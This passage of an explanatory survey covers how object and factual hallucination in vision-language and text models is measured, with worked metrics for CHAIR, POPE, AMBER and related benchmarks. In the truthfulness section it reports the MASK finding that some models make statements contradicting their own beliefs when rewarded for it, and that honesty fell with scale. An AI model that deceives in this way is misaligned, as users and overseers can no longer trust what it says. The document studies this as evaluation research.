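# Measuring object and factual hallucination in vision-language and text models: POPE, CounterFact and related benchmarks

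## What counts as a hallucination and what a test score can show

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce fluent text that is sometimes wrong, and researchers call many of these errors hallucinations. Suppose a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text) captions a photograph of a dinner table as "two plates, two glasses and a bottle of wine", but there is no bottle. The caption contains an object hallucination, a claim that an object is in an image when it is not. Now suppose a model given no image completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". The tower is in Seattle, so this is a factual error, a statement about the world that is false regardless of the input.

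Researchers measure both failures with benchmarks. A benchmark consists of test items, a scoring rule and a label for each item, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in an image. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records for checking whether an edit to a language model has made a chosen false answer more probable than the true one. Only POPE was designed to measure hallucination. The Space Needle sentence comes from Meng and colleagues, who wanted to produce the error. An ordinary GPT model completes the sentence with "Seattle", and they count an edit as a success if it makes the model place the tower in Paris.

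### Where the answers come from

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the truth only indirectly, through the text used to train the model. A tester can let the model write and grade the result, or can compare the probabilities of "Seattle" and "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in" without generating any text. These methods can disagree because "Seattle" may be much more probable than "Paris" but less probable than some third word.

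Li and colleagues describe the typical vision-language model of 2023 as three connected parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, an alignment network converts those numbers into a form that a language model can use, and the language model generates text from the image and the user's words. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately, then align them on images with captions, and finally fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images.

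The invented bottle can therefore have more than one cause, and the caption alone doesn't show which. The encoder may have mistaken a vase for a bottle, or the bottle may have come from the language model's prior, meaning what its training makes likely before it processes the current input, because dinner tables often have one.

### Wrong relative to what

The word "hallucination" has had several meanings. In computer vision, it first referred to the useful practice of filling in plausible detail when sharpening a low-resolution image (Chen, Min and colleagues, *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, 2025). In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. With chatbots, which often answer without a source, the term spread to factual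 errors in general.

In *HalluLens*, a benchmark for text models, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to narrow the term "hallucination" by tying it to what the model had access to. An intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. They define factuality as correctness against an outside authority, and do not count failures of factuality as hallucination.

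Their examples show how far this departs from everyday usage. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 says the most recent Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 that is false, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a model is given a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the Games were held in Paris. A model's description of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop is an extrinsic hallucination.

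The scheme extends fairly easily to images. The picture is part of the input, so the invented bottle is an intrinsic hallucination. The misplaced tower is a factual error and probably also an extrinsic hallucination, since almost any large body of text will include the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. This is hard to confirm because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, and even Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. So their definition of extrinsic hallucination, though clear, is hard to apply to any particular sentence.

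Chen and colleagues call both failures hallucination and divide them into faithfulness hallucination, which contradicts the input, and factuality hallucination, which contradicts established knowledge. Their example of the latter is a vision-language model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, which could equally be called a misreading of the picture. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such overlaps as evidence that the field is still working out its categories. The underlying distinction is simpler than the terminology, since an output is faithful if it agrees with the input and factually accurate if it agrees with the world.

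Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every test involves three choices, whether or not its designers write them down. A reference world fixes what is true. A view function fixes how much of that world the model can see, and a conflict policy fixes which source wins when sources disagree. An output y given an input x then contains a hallucination if at least one claim c in it comes out false:

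T(x, c) = false for some claim c in y,

where T is a function that returns "true", "false" or "unknown" under the chosen world and policy. A claim that nobody can evaluate counts as unknown and not as a hallucination. Their opening example is a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination; a researcher on open-ended question answering might not.

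Test results also depend on what the model must do with its reference world. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies this definition in artificial environments where the designers specify the whole truth. It tested a dozen frontier and open models. The frontier models made few errors about information they could observe directly, but still failed when they had to remember earlier observations or work out what would happen next.

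### Truthfulness and honesty

A model that gives a false answer may lack the fact, or may have it and state something else. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate these possibilities with definitions that range over every statement S:

- Truthful: if the model states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the model states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the model believes S, then S is true.

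An honest model is truthful if it has no false beliefs, but not otherwise. Real systems meet these conditions only to a degree, and Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

Truthfulness differs from factual accuracy in that a model that never states anything is trivially truthful and honest, whatever it believes. For example, a model that declines 90 out of 100 questions and answers the other ten correctly has stated no falsehoods, but a benchmark that counts correct answers gives it 10%. Whether a score measures truthfulness or how much a model knows can therefore depend on how the test treats abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know").

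Honesty is harder to test because it requires a definition of what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer it gives to neutral questions, if that answer stays consistent when they repeat the question or ask related ones. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and check whether its answer contradicts the belief. Across 27 models, the accuracy of beliefs rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently, but the result shows that accuracy can rise while honesty falls.

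*Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty, and notes that the usual evaluations check only whether the output is correct. Most benchmarks of factual knowledge therefore cannot distinguish the two. A model that says the Space Needle is in Paris scores zero whether it never learned the location or would answer "Seattle" under neutral questioning. Evans and colleagues accept this limitation and prefer truthfulness as a standard for AI systems, because a checker needs only the statement and the facts, and because rewarding honesty alone could favour systems that come to believe convenient falsehoods.

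### A doctored photograph

Someone pastes the Space Needle into a photograph of Paris, beside the Seine. A user uploads the picture and asks a vision-language model what it shows. The model replies, "The Space Needle, standing beside the Seine."

The reply is faithful to its input, so it contains no intrinsic hallucination, and a benchmark that asks whether a tower is in the image would correctly accept "yes". The reply is true as a description of the picture but false as a statement about where the tower stands. Whether it counts as factually accurate depends on what Liu and colleagues call the conflict policy, which specifies whether the picture overrides general knowledge or the reverse. If the test designer has not set this policy, whoever grades the answers will have to choose one.

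On truthfulness, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary system could feasibly have recognised as such. They would usually excuse a falsehood that came from misleading information supplied by someone else. This excuse seems to apply when a system is misled by a doctored picture of an obscure village church. It is much weaker for the Space Needle, whose location is common knowledge.

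Testing for honesty would require asking the model, without the picture, where the tower is. If it answers "Seattle" but still tells the user as plain fact that the tower is in Paris, its statement conflicts with its belief. Even this test is unreliable, because the photograph may have changed the belief. For this reason, Ren and colleagues exclude prompts that offer new evidence.

A better reply would be that the picture shows the Space Needle beside the Seine, but the real tower is in Seattle, so the image is probably a composite. This reply does well on all four notions, but a yes-or-no benchmark cannot score it higher than a bare "yes".

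### Counting right and wrong answers

A probe question is a short closed question about one object or one fact. A negative question is a probe question whose correct answer is "no" because the object is absent. When the object is present, "yes" is a true positive and "no" is a false negative, meaning the model missed the object. On a negative question, "no" is a true negative and "yes" is a false positive, which on an object test is a hallucination. The counts below are invented and cover three models that each answer 100 questions, half of them negative.

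| | Eager model | Cautious model | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 45 | 30 | 50 |
| False negatives (FN) | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| False positives (FP) | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| True negatives (TN) | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Precision | 69.2% | 85.7% | 50% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| F1 score | 78.3% | 70.6% | 66.7% |
| Yes rate | 65% | 35% | 100% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of present objects that the model confirms. The yes rate is the share of all questions to which it answers "yes". The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

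F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Li and colleagues chose F1 as POPE's main metric. Its formula contains no true negatives, so a model gets no direct credit for correctly saying that an object is absent. In the table, the eager model invents four times as many objects as the cautious one and has the same accuracy, but its F1 is almost eight points higher. A model that always answered "no" would never hallucinate, but its F1 would be zero. To see how often a model invents objects, readers should look at the false positives, or at least read F1 together with the yes rate.

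In the POPE paper, Li and colleagues describe precision and recall as the rates of correct answers to questions whose answers are "yes" and "no" respectively. This wording can mislead readers because the reported scores follow the usual definitions, as shown by a model that answered "yes" every time and got a precision of 50 and a recall of 100.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or rewords it slightly. Validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts these ideas from psychological testing to check hallucination benchmarks for vision-language models.

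One study measured a benchmark's reliability by running it twice on the same models with different random seeds, then again with reworded prompts, and correlating the scores. Rewording a yes-or-no question also reversed its correct answer, so a habitual "yes" that was right on the original was wrong on the reworded version. The yes-or-no benchmarks were very reliable when repeated but had poor reliability when reworded. A high correlation shows only that models keep their relative positions, and all of them could score ten points lower on the reworded version without changing the correlation.

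To assess a benchmark's validity, human reviewers check a sample of its items and count how many have a correct label and fit the type of hallucination the benchmark is meant to cover. Reviewers also judge the models' answers, and Yan and colleagues correlate those judgements with the automatic scores.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can be reliable, giving the same score every time, even though its items leave out part of what they should cover. For example, a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7% every time it is tested on a balanced set, regardless of what the pictures show.

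*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the phenomenon of interest, so a benchmark can be valid for some claims and not for others. POPE's questions are about whether objects are present, and Li and colleagues left number, attributes and position for later work. A good POPE score is therefore no evidence that a model counts objects correctly. CounterFact's scores are evidence of whether an edit to a model worked. Using them to rank ordinary models by truthfulness would require a further argument, which Meng and colleagues had no reason to make.

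Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so it is difficult to know how many of the published differences between models are larger than chance alone would produce.

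## Counting invented objects in image captions

The most direct way to test whether a vision-language model invents objects is to have it describe photographs and count the objects it mentions that aren't in them. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, automated this count with a metric called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). CHAIR predates today's vision-language models, but researchers still report it in 2026.

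### How CHAIR scores a caption

CHAIR relies on MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions and object outlines made by people. The outlines cover 80 classes of object, such as person, dog and bench, and CHAIR is limited to these classes.

For each photograph, the program first lists the classes that are present, combining those that annotators outlined with those that appear in the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made the hallucination rates too high. Annotators outlined a table only if it was a dining table, whereas caption writers also say "table" for coffee tables and side tables. But caption writers leave out much of what is in the picture.

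The program then processes the model's caption:

1. It splits the caption into words and makes each word singular.
2. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 classes, so that "player" becomes "person", and drops words that are not on the list.
3. It treats certain two-word names as units, so that "hot dog" does not add a dog.
4. It compares the resulting classes with the photograph's list, and any class missing from that list is a hallucination.

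Two rates follow:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

The first is a per-object rate and the second a per-caption rate. For both, lower is better.

Rohrbach and colleagues give an example in which two models caption a photograph of a woman on the phone. Neural Baby Talk produces "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," and TopDown produces "A woman is talking on a cell phone." The photograph has no bench, so one of the three objects in the first caption (person, cell phone and bench) is invented. Both objects in the second caption are in the photograph. Over the two captions, the per-object rate is 1/5, or 20%, and the per-caption rate is 1/2, or 50%. If the woman is standing, "sitting" is also a mistake, but CHAIR does not count it because it is not an object.

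### Ordinary caption metrics and human judges

Before CHAIR, researchers mostly graded captions by their similarity to human ones, using metrics such as CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE. A caption with a wrong object can still score well on these metrics if enough of its wording matches the references. In the example above, CIDEr is 0.87 for the caption with the invented bench and 0.54 for the correct one. SPICE is also higher for the caption with the bench, while METEOR is slightly higher for the correct one.

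Models with better scores on the ordinary metrics usually hallucinated less, but there were exceptions. Training TopDown to maximise CIDEr directly raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. For individual captions, the ordinary metrics correlated weakly with the absence of hallucination, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.32 for the three models that Rohrbach and colleagues examined.

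"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" also reports ratings from crowd workers, who scored captions from five models for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with these ratings, and adding CHAIR raised it to 0.32. Adding CHAIR to METEOR and SPICE produced similarly small gains. Because the workers rated overall caption quality, this is evidence that CHAIR adds something to the older metrics, but it doesn't test whether CHAIR is right about particular objects.

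The 2018 study also offers some evidence on where invented objects come from. Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the text alone. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", written about a picture with no fork, the text-only model's first guess for the last word was "fork". Captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the text-only model's predictions, which suggests that they relied more heavily on language priors.

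### Longer captions have higher rates

The 2018 captions were about nine words long, and Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious correlation between their average length and the hallucination rate. Vision-language models can write much longer captions. In the study that introduced POPE, Li and colleagues ran CHAIR on five of these models, using two instructions that mean nearly the same thing: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". Rates are percentages, and length is the average caption length.

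| Model | Short caption: per object | Per caption | Length | Brief description: per object | Per caption | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8 | 25.4 | 35.8 | 30.2 | 76.8 | 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 10.5 | 32.7 | 64.3 | 18.8 | 62.7 | 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1 | 15.0 | 11.6 | 18.2 | 36.2 | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 24.7 | 9.2 | 31.5 | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |

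LLaVA's per-caption rate nearly doubled, from 32.7% under the first instruction to 62.7% under the second, and mPLUG-Owl's tripled, from 25.4% to 76.8%. This reversed their ranking, so a choice between the two models based on these results would depend partly on the wording of the prompt.

Some of the increase occurs because longer captions mention more objects. If each mentioned object has an independent 5% chance of being invented, about 14% of captions with three objects will contain a hallucination, compared with about 40% of captions with ten. But the per-object rates also rose in longer captions for every model except InstructBLIP. Length can't be the whole explanation, since MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions and had the second-lowest rates.

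InstructBLIP has the lowest rates in the table and the shortest captions. It may recognise objects better than the other models, or it may just describe less of each image. CHAIR cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not penalise omissions, so a model that captioned every image "an interesting scene" would have a per-caption rate of zero.

A CHAIR score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of coverage, the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions. Some researchers report F1, which falls when a caption leaves out objects that are present. *Attention Reallocation* (2025), for example, describes a method that cut Qwen2-VL's per-caption rate from 30.0% to 21.0% while keeping its F1 about the same. Without the F1 score, a reader couldn't tell whether the method had simply shortened the captions.

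Published rates also depend on where the tester cuts the caption off. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) sets a limit of 140 tokens, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) sets it at 512. Both prompt for a detailed description, which can run past the shorter limit, so their CHAIR scores are not comparable even for the same model.

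### AMBER adds coverage

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that reports coverage. Its 1,004 images come from a part of MSCOCO without public annotations and from a free photo site, chosen to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. Annotators marked every visible object in each image, including the floor and the carpet, which gave 337 kinds of object across the set. They also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate in that scene.

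A model receives the instruction "Describe this image." A standard language toolkit extracts the nouns from its answer, and the program keeps those that are among the 337 kinds. If R is the resulting set of objects, A is the set of objects in the image and H is the set of likely inventions, then:

CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Cog = |R ∩ H| / |R|

A fourth figure, Hal, is the share of captions whose CHAIR is above zero, so it corresponds to the original per-caption rate. AMBER's CHAIR is close to the original per-object rate but not identical, because Wang and colleagues calculate it for each caption and then average the results. For the two captions about the woman on the phone, AMBER's CHAIR is 17%, while the original formula gives 20%.

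GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, had at least one hallucination in 30.7% of its captions, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL. GPT-4V's captions contained more hallucinations because they mentioned more objects. They included 67.1% of the annotated objects, against 49.4% for Qwen-VL, and their per-object hallucination rate was slightly lower (4.6% against 5.5%). When Wang and colleagues cut captions off at different points, the longer versions tended to include more of the annotated objects and more hallucinations.

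AMBER also has a yes-or-no part with 14,216 questions about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and whether two objects touch. Wang and colleagues treat "no" as the positive answer, so recall is the share of questions with the correct answer "no" that the model gets right. All 4,924 existence questions ask about absent objects, so any model that ever says "no" has 100% precision on them, and a model that always said "no" would score perfectly. GPT-4V answered 89.6% of the existence questions correctly. Its accuracy was lower on attribute questions (80.4%) and relation questions (84.0%), which have both kinds of answer.

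Wang and colleagues calculate the overall AMBER Score by averaging the F1 of the yes-or-no part with one minus CHAIR. The score again leaves out coverage, so a model can improve it by writing shorter captions, and the separate figures are more informative.

AMBER doesn't use a language model as a judge, which makes it cheap and repeatable. Its score for a caption depends entirely on the noun extractor and the list, and Wang and colleagues report that the extractor makes mistakes. It can mistake the colour "orange" for a fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object.

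### What word matching gets wrong

CHAIR makes the same kind of mistake, and *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives several examples. If a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to spend an afternoon, CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. Words printed on a shirt can cause the same error. The word "orange" caused errors so often that the study excluded it from its analyses, though including it did not change the conclusions.

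Other errors in CHAIR make a model look better than it is. If a picture shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR counts no hallucination, because the class "person" is present. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a model calls a goose a duck. CHAIR's synonym list puts both words under "bird", so the mistake isn't counted. In another example, a model mentions scissors, a pencil, a spool, thread and a mat, and CHAIR checks only the scissors.

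The labels are incomplete. *CLOSE* (2026) takes the objects that CHAIR flags as hallucinations and uses another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to check for them in the image. It counts a hallucination as confirmed only if the second model classifies the object as absent in two separate passes. Some of the flagged objects are in the image, but annotators missed them. Others are misread words, such as "vessel sink", a type of washbasin that CHAIR counts as a boat. This check can only remove false positives, since it never examines words outside CHAIR's list. A simpler precaution, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes as common, is to run CHAIR on human captions too. People rarely invent objects, so a high hallucination rate in their captions would suggest faulty labels.

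### OpenCHAIR and ALOHa replace the word list

OpenCHAIR, a benchmark by Ben-Kish and colleagues, removes the limit of 80 object classes. Since no photograph collection has labels for every possible object, they start from captions instead. A language model, Llama-2, writes new captions in the style of MSCOCO but with more varied objects, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, creates a picture for each. Removing the 3% of pairs that did not match well left about 5,000 images with some 2,400 types of object, such as corkscrews and wheelchairs. More than half of these types appear three times or fewer.

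To score a model, the program extracts the objects from its caption and asks a language model whether an image with the original caption would contain each one. Ben-Kish and colleagues checked more than 400 of these decisions by hand, and did the same for CHAIR on CHAIR's own images. Because most objects in captions are real, they used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on real and invented objects. OpenCHAIR's balanced accuracy was between 93.0% and 94.5%, depending on the captioning model, and CHAIR's was between 77.4% and 89.9%.

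The judge never looks at the image, which introduces a new source of error. If the caption used as the prompt was "a dog with a hat running near a tree", the generator may well have drawn a fence too. A model that correctly mentions the fence can then be counted as hallucinating because the caption does not include one. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge this. *AdaIAT* (2026) uses a version in which the judge can also answer "uncertain", and excludes those objects from the rate. This should keep some correct mentions from being counted as hallucinations, but it also removes the hardest cases from the score. A model's behaviour on generated pictures also may not carry over to photographs.

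*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) keeps real photographs and human captions but replaces exact matching with a measure of similarity. GPT-3.5 extracts the objects from the model's caption and from the human ones, and an object detector adds those it finds in the image to the reference list. A second program turns each object's name into a list of numbers, with similar lists for names with similar meanings. ALOHa then pairs each object in the model's caption with at most one reference object, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. An object with a low similarity score is probably invented, and the caption gets the score of its lowest-scoring object. Calling a dog a "wolf" therefore lowers the score less than calling it a "potato". ALOHa does not penalise objects that the caption describes as uncertain, as in "possibly a Frisbee".

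Petryk and colleagues compared ALOHa with CHAIR on HAT, a set of captions in which experts had marked the hallucinations. Among captions with an error, ALOHa's lowest-scoring object was a hallucination in 20.3% of cases, while CHAIR correctly identified a hallucination in 6.7%. HAT is difficult because it also includes wrong verbs and relations, which neither metric is designed to find.

Petryk and colleagues also compared CHAIR and ALOHa on FOIL, an existing dataset that takes correct MSCOCO captions and swaps one object for a similar one, such as "car" for "bus". CHAIR found the swapped object in 79.0% of cases and ALOHa in only 40.0%. When the researchers built the same kind of test with objects outside MSCOCO's classes, CHAIR fell to 14.4% and ALOHa reached 45.2%. CHAIR's word list is therefore still better at catching swaps among MSCOCO's 80 classes.

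ALOHa's language model can misread the caption, and results may change when the provider updates or withdraws the model. Similarity scores can also hide a mistake, as when an invented electric guitar got a high score because the reference mentioned an acoustic one. *OVFact* (2025) points out that the pairing step also needs a complete list of reference objects. If the list omits a lamp that is in the image, a correct "lamp" in the caption has to be paired with another object. Neither ALOHa nor OpenCHAIR measures coverage.

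### FaithScore checks claims against the image

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses no reference captions. It adapts the claim-by-claim checking that researchers use for text. ChatGPT picks out the parts of an answer that describe the picture, leaving aside opinions and background knowledge, and breaks them into small claims about objects, colours, numbers and relations. A vision-language model then checks each claim against the image, and the score is the share of claims it marks as correct. The method can test free-form answers to questions as well as captions, and it can catch errors such as saying that a man is standing on a car when he is beside it.

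FaithScore's correlation with human ratings of answers from two models was 0.48, while CHAIR's was 0.17. The comparison somewhat favors FaithScore because the ratings covered all types of visual error, most of which CHAIR was not designed to detect. The annotators also worked from an editable list of claims that ChatGPT had already extracted, so their ratings were not fully independent of FaithScore.

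Each step adds errors. ChatGPT correctly identified which parts of an answer were descriptive 90.7% of the time, and the best verifier, LLaVA-1.5, judged 85.1% of the claims correctly. Jing and colleagues then used LLaVA-1.5 to grade six models, including LLaVA-1.5 itself, which came first with 0.857, ahead of the original LLaVA with 0.836. LLaVA-1.5 may be the best of the six, but a model that mistakes a vase for a bottle when writing an answer could easily make the same mistake when checking it. Its two-point lead is also small compared with its 15% error rate as a verifier.

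FaithScore doesn't solve the problem of coverage either. InstructBLIP's score fell from 0.895 for answers with one object to 0.662 for answers with ten, so a model can still score higher by saying less. Jing and colleagues recognise this and recommend reporting average answer length alongside the score. Length is easy to measure but a poor substitute for coverage, because a long answer can describe only one object.

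### Results for newer models

Most CHAIR results from 2025 and 2026 come from papers that propose ways to reduce hallucination, and these often test older open models. *CLOSE* and *AdaIAT*, both from 2026, report results for LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. *SAKED* (2026) tested five vision-language models and found an average per-caption rate of 42.8% and a per-object rate of 11.0% when the models always chose the most probable next token. *Attention Reallocation* reports rates of 30.0% and 8.9% for Qwen2-VL before any correction.

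These per-caption rates are far above the 7.4% to 17.7% that Rohrbach and colleagues found in 2018. The newer models wrote detailed descriptions and the older ones wrote single sentences, so the higher rates don't show that captioning has got worse. The per-object rates have changed much less, and the newer figures fall within the 2018 range of 5.4% to 12.9%.

Other tests provide recent figures for the large commercial models. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports overall hallucination rates of 26.0% for GPT-5, 27.7% for GPT-5.2 and 32.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. These rates combine several categories of hallucination, so they are weak evidence about captions in particular, but they show no improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

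*HalluCXR* (2026) is closer to CHAIR in method, since it searches model-written interpretations of chest X-rays for keywords, accounting for negation. It found hallucination rates of 71.1% for GPT-5.1 and 71.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Interpreting X-rays is a specialist task, and these rates can't be compared with CHAIR's. GPT-5.1's rate was no higher than Gemini's, even though its answers were about 60% longer.

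## POPE: yes-or-no questions about objects

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks a model yes-or-no questions about objects the tester picks, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" This prevents the model from lowering its error count by mentioning less, as it can in captions, where coverage figures only partly make up for the problem. The scoring program only has to find a "yes" or a "no" in the reply, so it needs no synonym list or judge.

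### Building the questions

Li and colleagues drew 500 images at random from the validation part of MSCOCO, the same photograph collection that CHAIR uses, and kept to images with more than three annotated objects. For each image they produced six questions from a single template, "Is there a/an [object] in the image?" Three name objects that are present and three name objects that are absent. In their notation, the item for one image is

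⟨x, {q(o_i), a_i}⟩, with i running from 1 to 6,

where x is the image, o_i an object, q(o_i) the question about it and a_i the label, "yes" or "no".

The present objects come from the annotations. Li and colleagues choose the absent ones in three ways, and each way gives a separate set, or split, of 3,000 questions:

- Random sampling takes any classes that are not in the image.
- Popular sampling takes the three most frequent classes in the whole image collection that are not in this image.
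- Adversarial sampling ranks all classes by how often they occur together with the objects in this image, then takes the top three that are absent.

In an invented example, a photograph shows an office desk with a person, a chair, a laptop and a cup. The "yes" questions could be about the person, the laptop and the cup in all three splits. The absent objects might be as follows:

| Split | Absent objects |
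|---|---|
| Random | giraffe, surfboard, toaster |
| Popular | car, dining table, bottle |
| Adversarial | keyboard, mouse, book |

A model can correctly answer "no" about the giraffe if it only recognizes the scene as some kind of office. To answer "no" about the mouse, it has to identify what is on the desk, because most desks with a laptop also have a mouse, and a model that relies on that prior will answer "yes".

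### Why common objects and their usual companions

Li and colleagues based the popular and adversarial splits on what models had invented in captions. They hypothesized that models tend to invent objects that are frequent in their training data and objects that usually accompany whatever is in the picture. Developers had built most of the training instructions for these models from MSCOCO, so Li and colleagues used object counts in MSCOCO as a stand-in for the training data.

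For each image i, they took the objects that a model had invented and worked out what share belonged to the ten most frequent classes. They then averaged over the n images:

HR@10 = (1/n) × Σ [invented objects in the top ten / all invented objects]

This hit ratio was 0.42 for MultiModal-GPT, 0.46 for both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and 0.55 for mPLUG-Owl. So about half of the invented objects came from ten of the 80 classes. The top thirty classes accounted for 67% to 75%.

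To test the second hypothesis, the researchers repeated the calculation with the ten object classes that most often appear alongside a given object. Those ten classes made up 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects in images with a dining table, 52% to 59% in images with chairs, and 60% to 76% in images with cars.

These figures don't separate the two hypotheses very well. The lists overlap because a class as common as "person" appears with almost everything. The hit ratio counts hallucinations without dividing by mentions, so a model that mentions chairs very often will hallucinate them more often, even if each mention is likely to be correct. This matters little for choosing test questions, because the aim was to ask about objects that models do hallucinate.

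### The results of 2023

Li and colleagues tested five models that are now mainly of historical interest. The false positive rate in the table is the share of questions whose correct answer is "no" to which the model answered "yes". It can be calculated from the yes rate and recall (in its standard sense) that they report. All figures are percentages.

| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | Yes rate, adversarial | False positive rate, random | False positive rate, adversarial |
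|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89.29 | 83.45 | 78.45 | 68.97 | 16.5 | 44.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.86 | 72.21 | 71.37 | 66.67 | 27.0 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA | 68.65 | 67.72 | 66.98 | 99.10 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 68.06 | 66.79 | 66.82 | 98.67 | 92.9 | 98.0 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.68 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 100.00 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

InstructBLIP's F1 fell by about eleven points from the random to the adversarial split. Its recall hardly changed (93.93% against 93.33%), so nearly all of the fall came from false positives. It wrongly said "yes" for about one in six random absent objects and nearly one in two adversarial ones. Its hallucination rate therefore almost tripled, a larger change than the drop in F1 suggests.

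LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to at least 95% of questions in every split. Li and colleagues call these models overconfident. Because the models answered "yes" to almost everything, their scores are very weak evidence of which objects they could recognise.

A POPE score is also a poor guide to how well a model answers other questions about pictures. On images from A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need background knowledge, MiniGPT-4 had a higher POPE score than LLaVA (72.47 against 66.64) but a much lower score on the original questions (38.69 against 50.51). A tendency to say "yes" does not hurt a model on questions that ask for a name or a place.

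### The score for always saying "yes"

MultiModal-GPT's 66.67 is the score of a constant "yes" on a balanced set. Suppose, more generally, that a program ignores the picture and says "yes" at random with probability q. Each split has 1,500 questions with each label, so on average the program has 1,500q true positives, 1,500q false positives and 1,500(1 − q) false negatives. Putting these averages into the F1 formula gives

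F1 = 2q / (2q + 1).

A coin toss (q = 0.5) therefore has an F1 of 50% and a constant "yes" (q = 1) has an F1 of 66.7%, though both ignore the picture and have an accuracy of 50%. F1 rewards guessing "yes", which on this test means claiming that absent objects are there. LLaVA's adversarial F1 of 66.98% is only 0.3 points above the score for always answering "yes".

### Rewording the question

CHAIR scores had varied a great deal when the instruction changed, so Li and colleagues wanted a more stable test. They ran LLaVA with four wordings of the POPE question and four of the caption request.

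| POPE question | F1 | Caption request | CHAIR, per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a … in the image? | 68.65 | Generate a short caption | 10.50 |
| Does the image contain a …? | 66.83 | Provide a brief description | 18.80 |
| Have you noticed a … in the image? | 66.67 | Generate a concise description | 14.60 |
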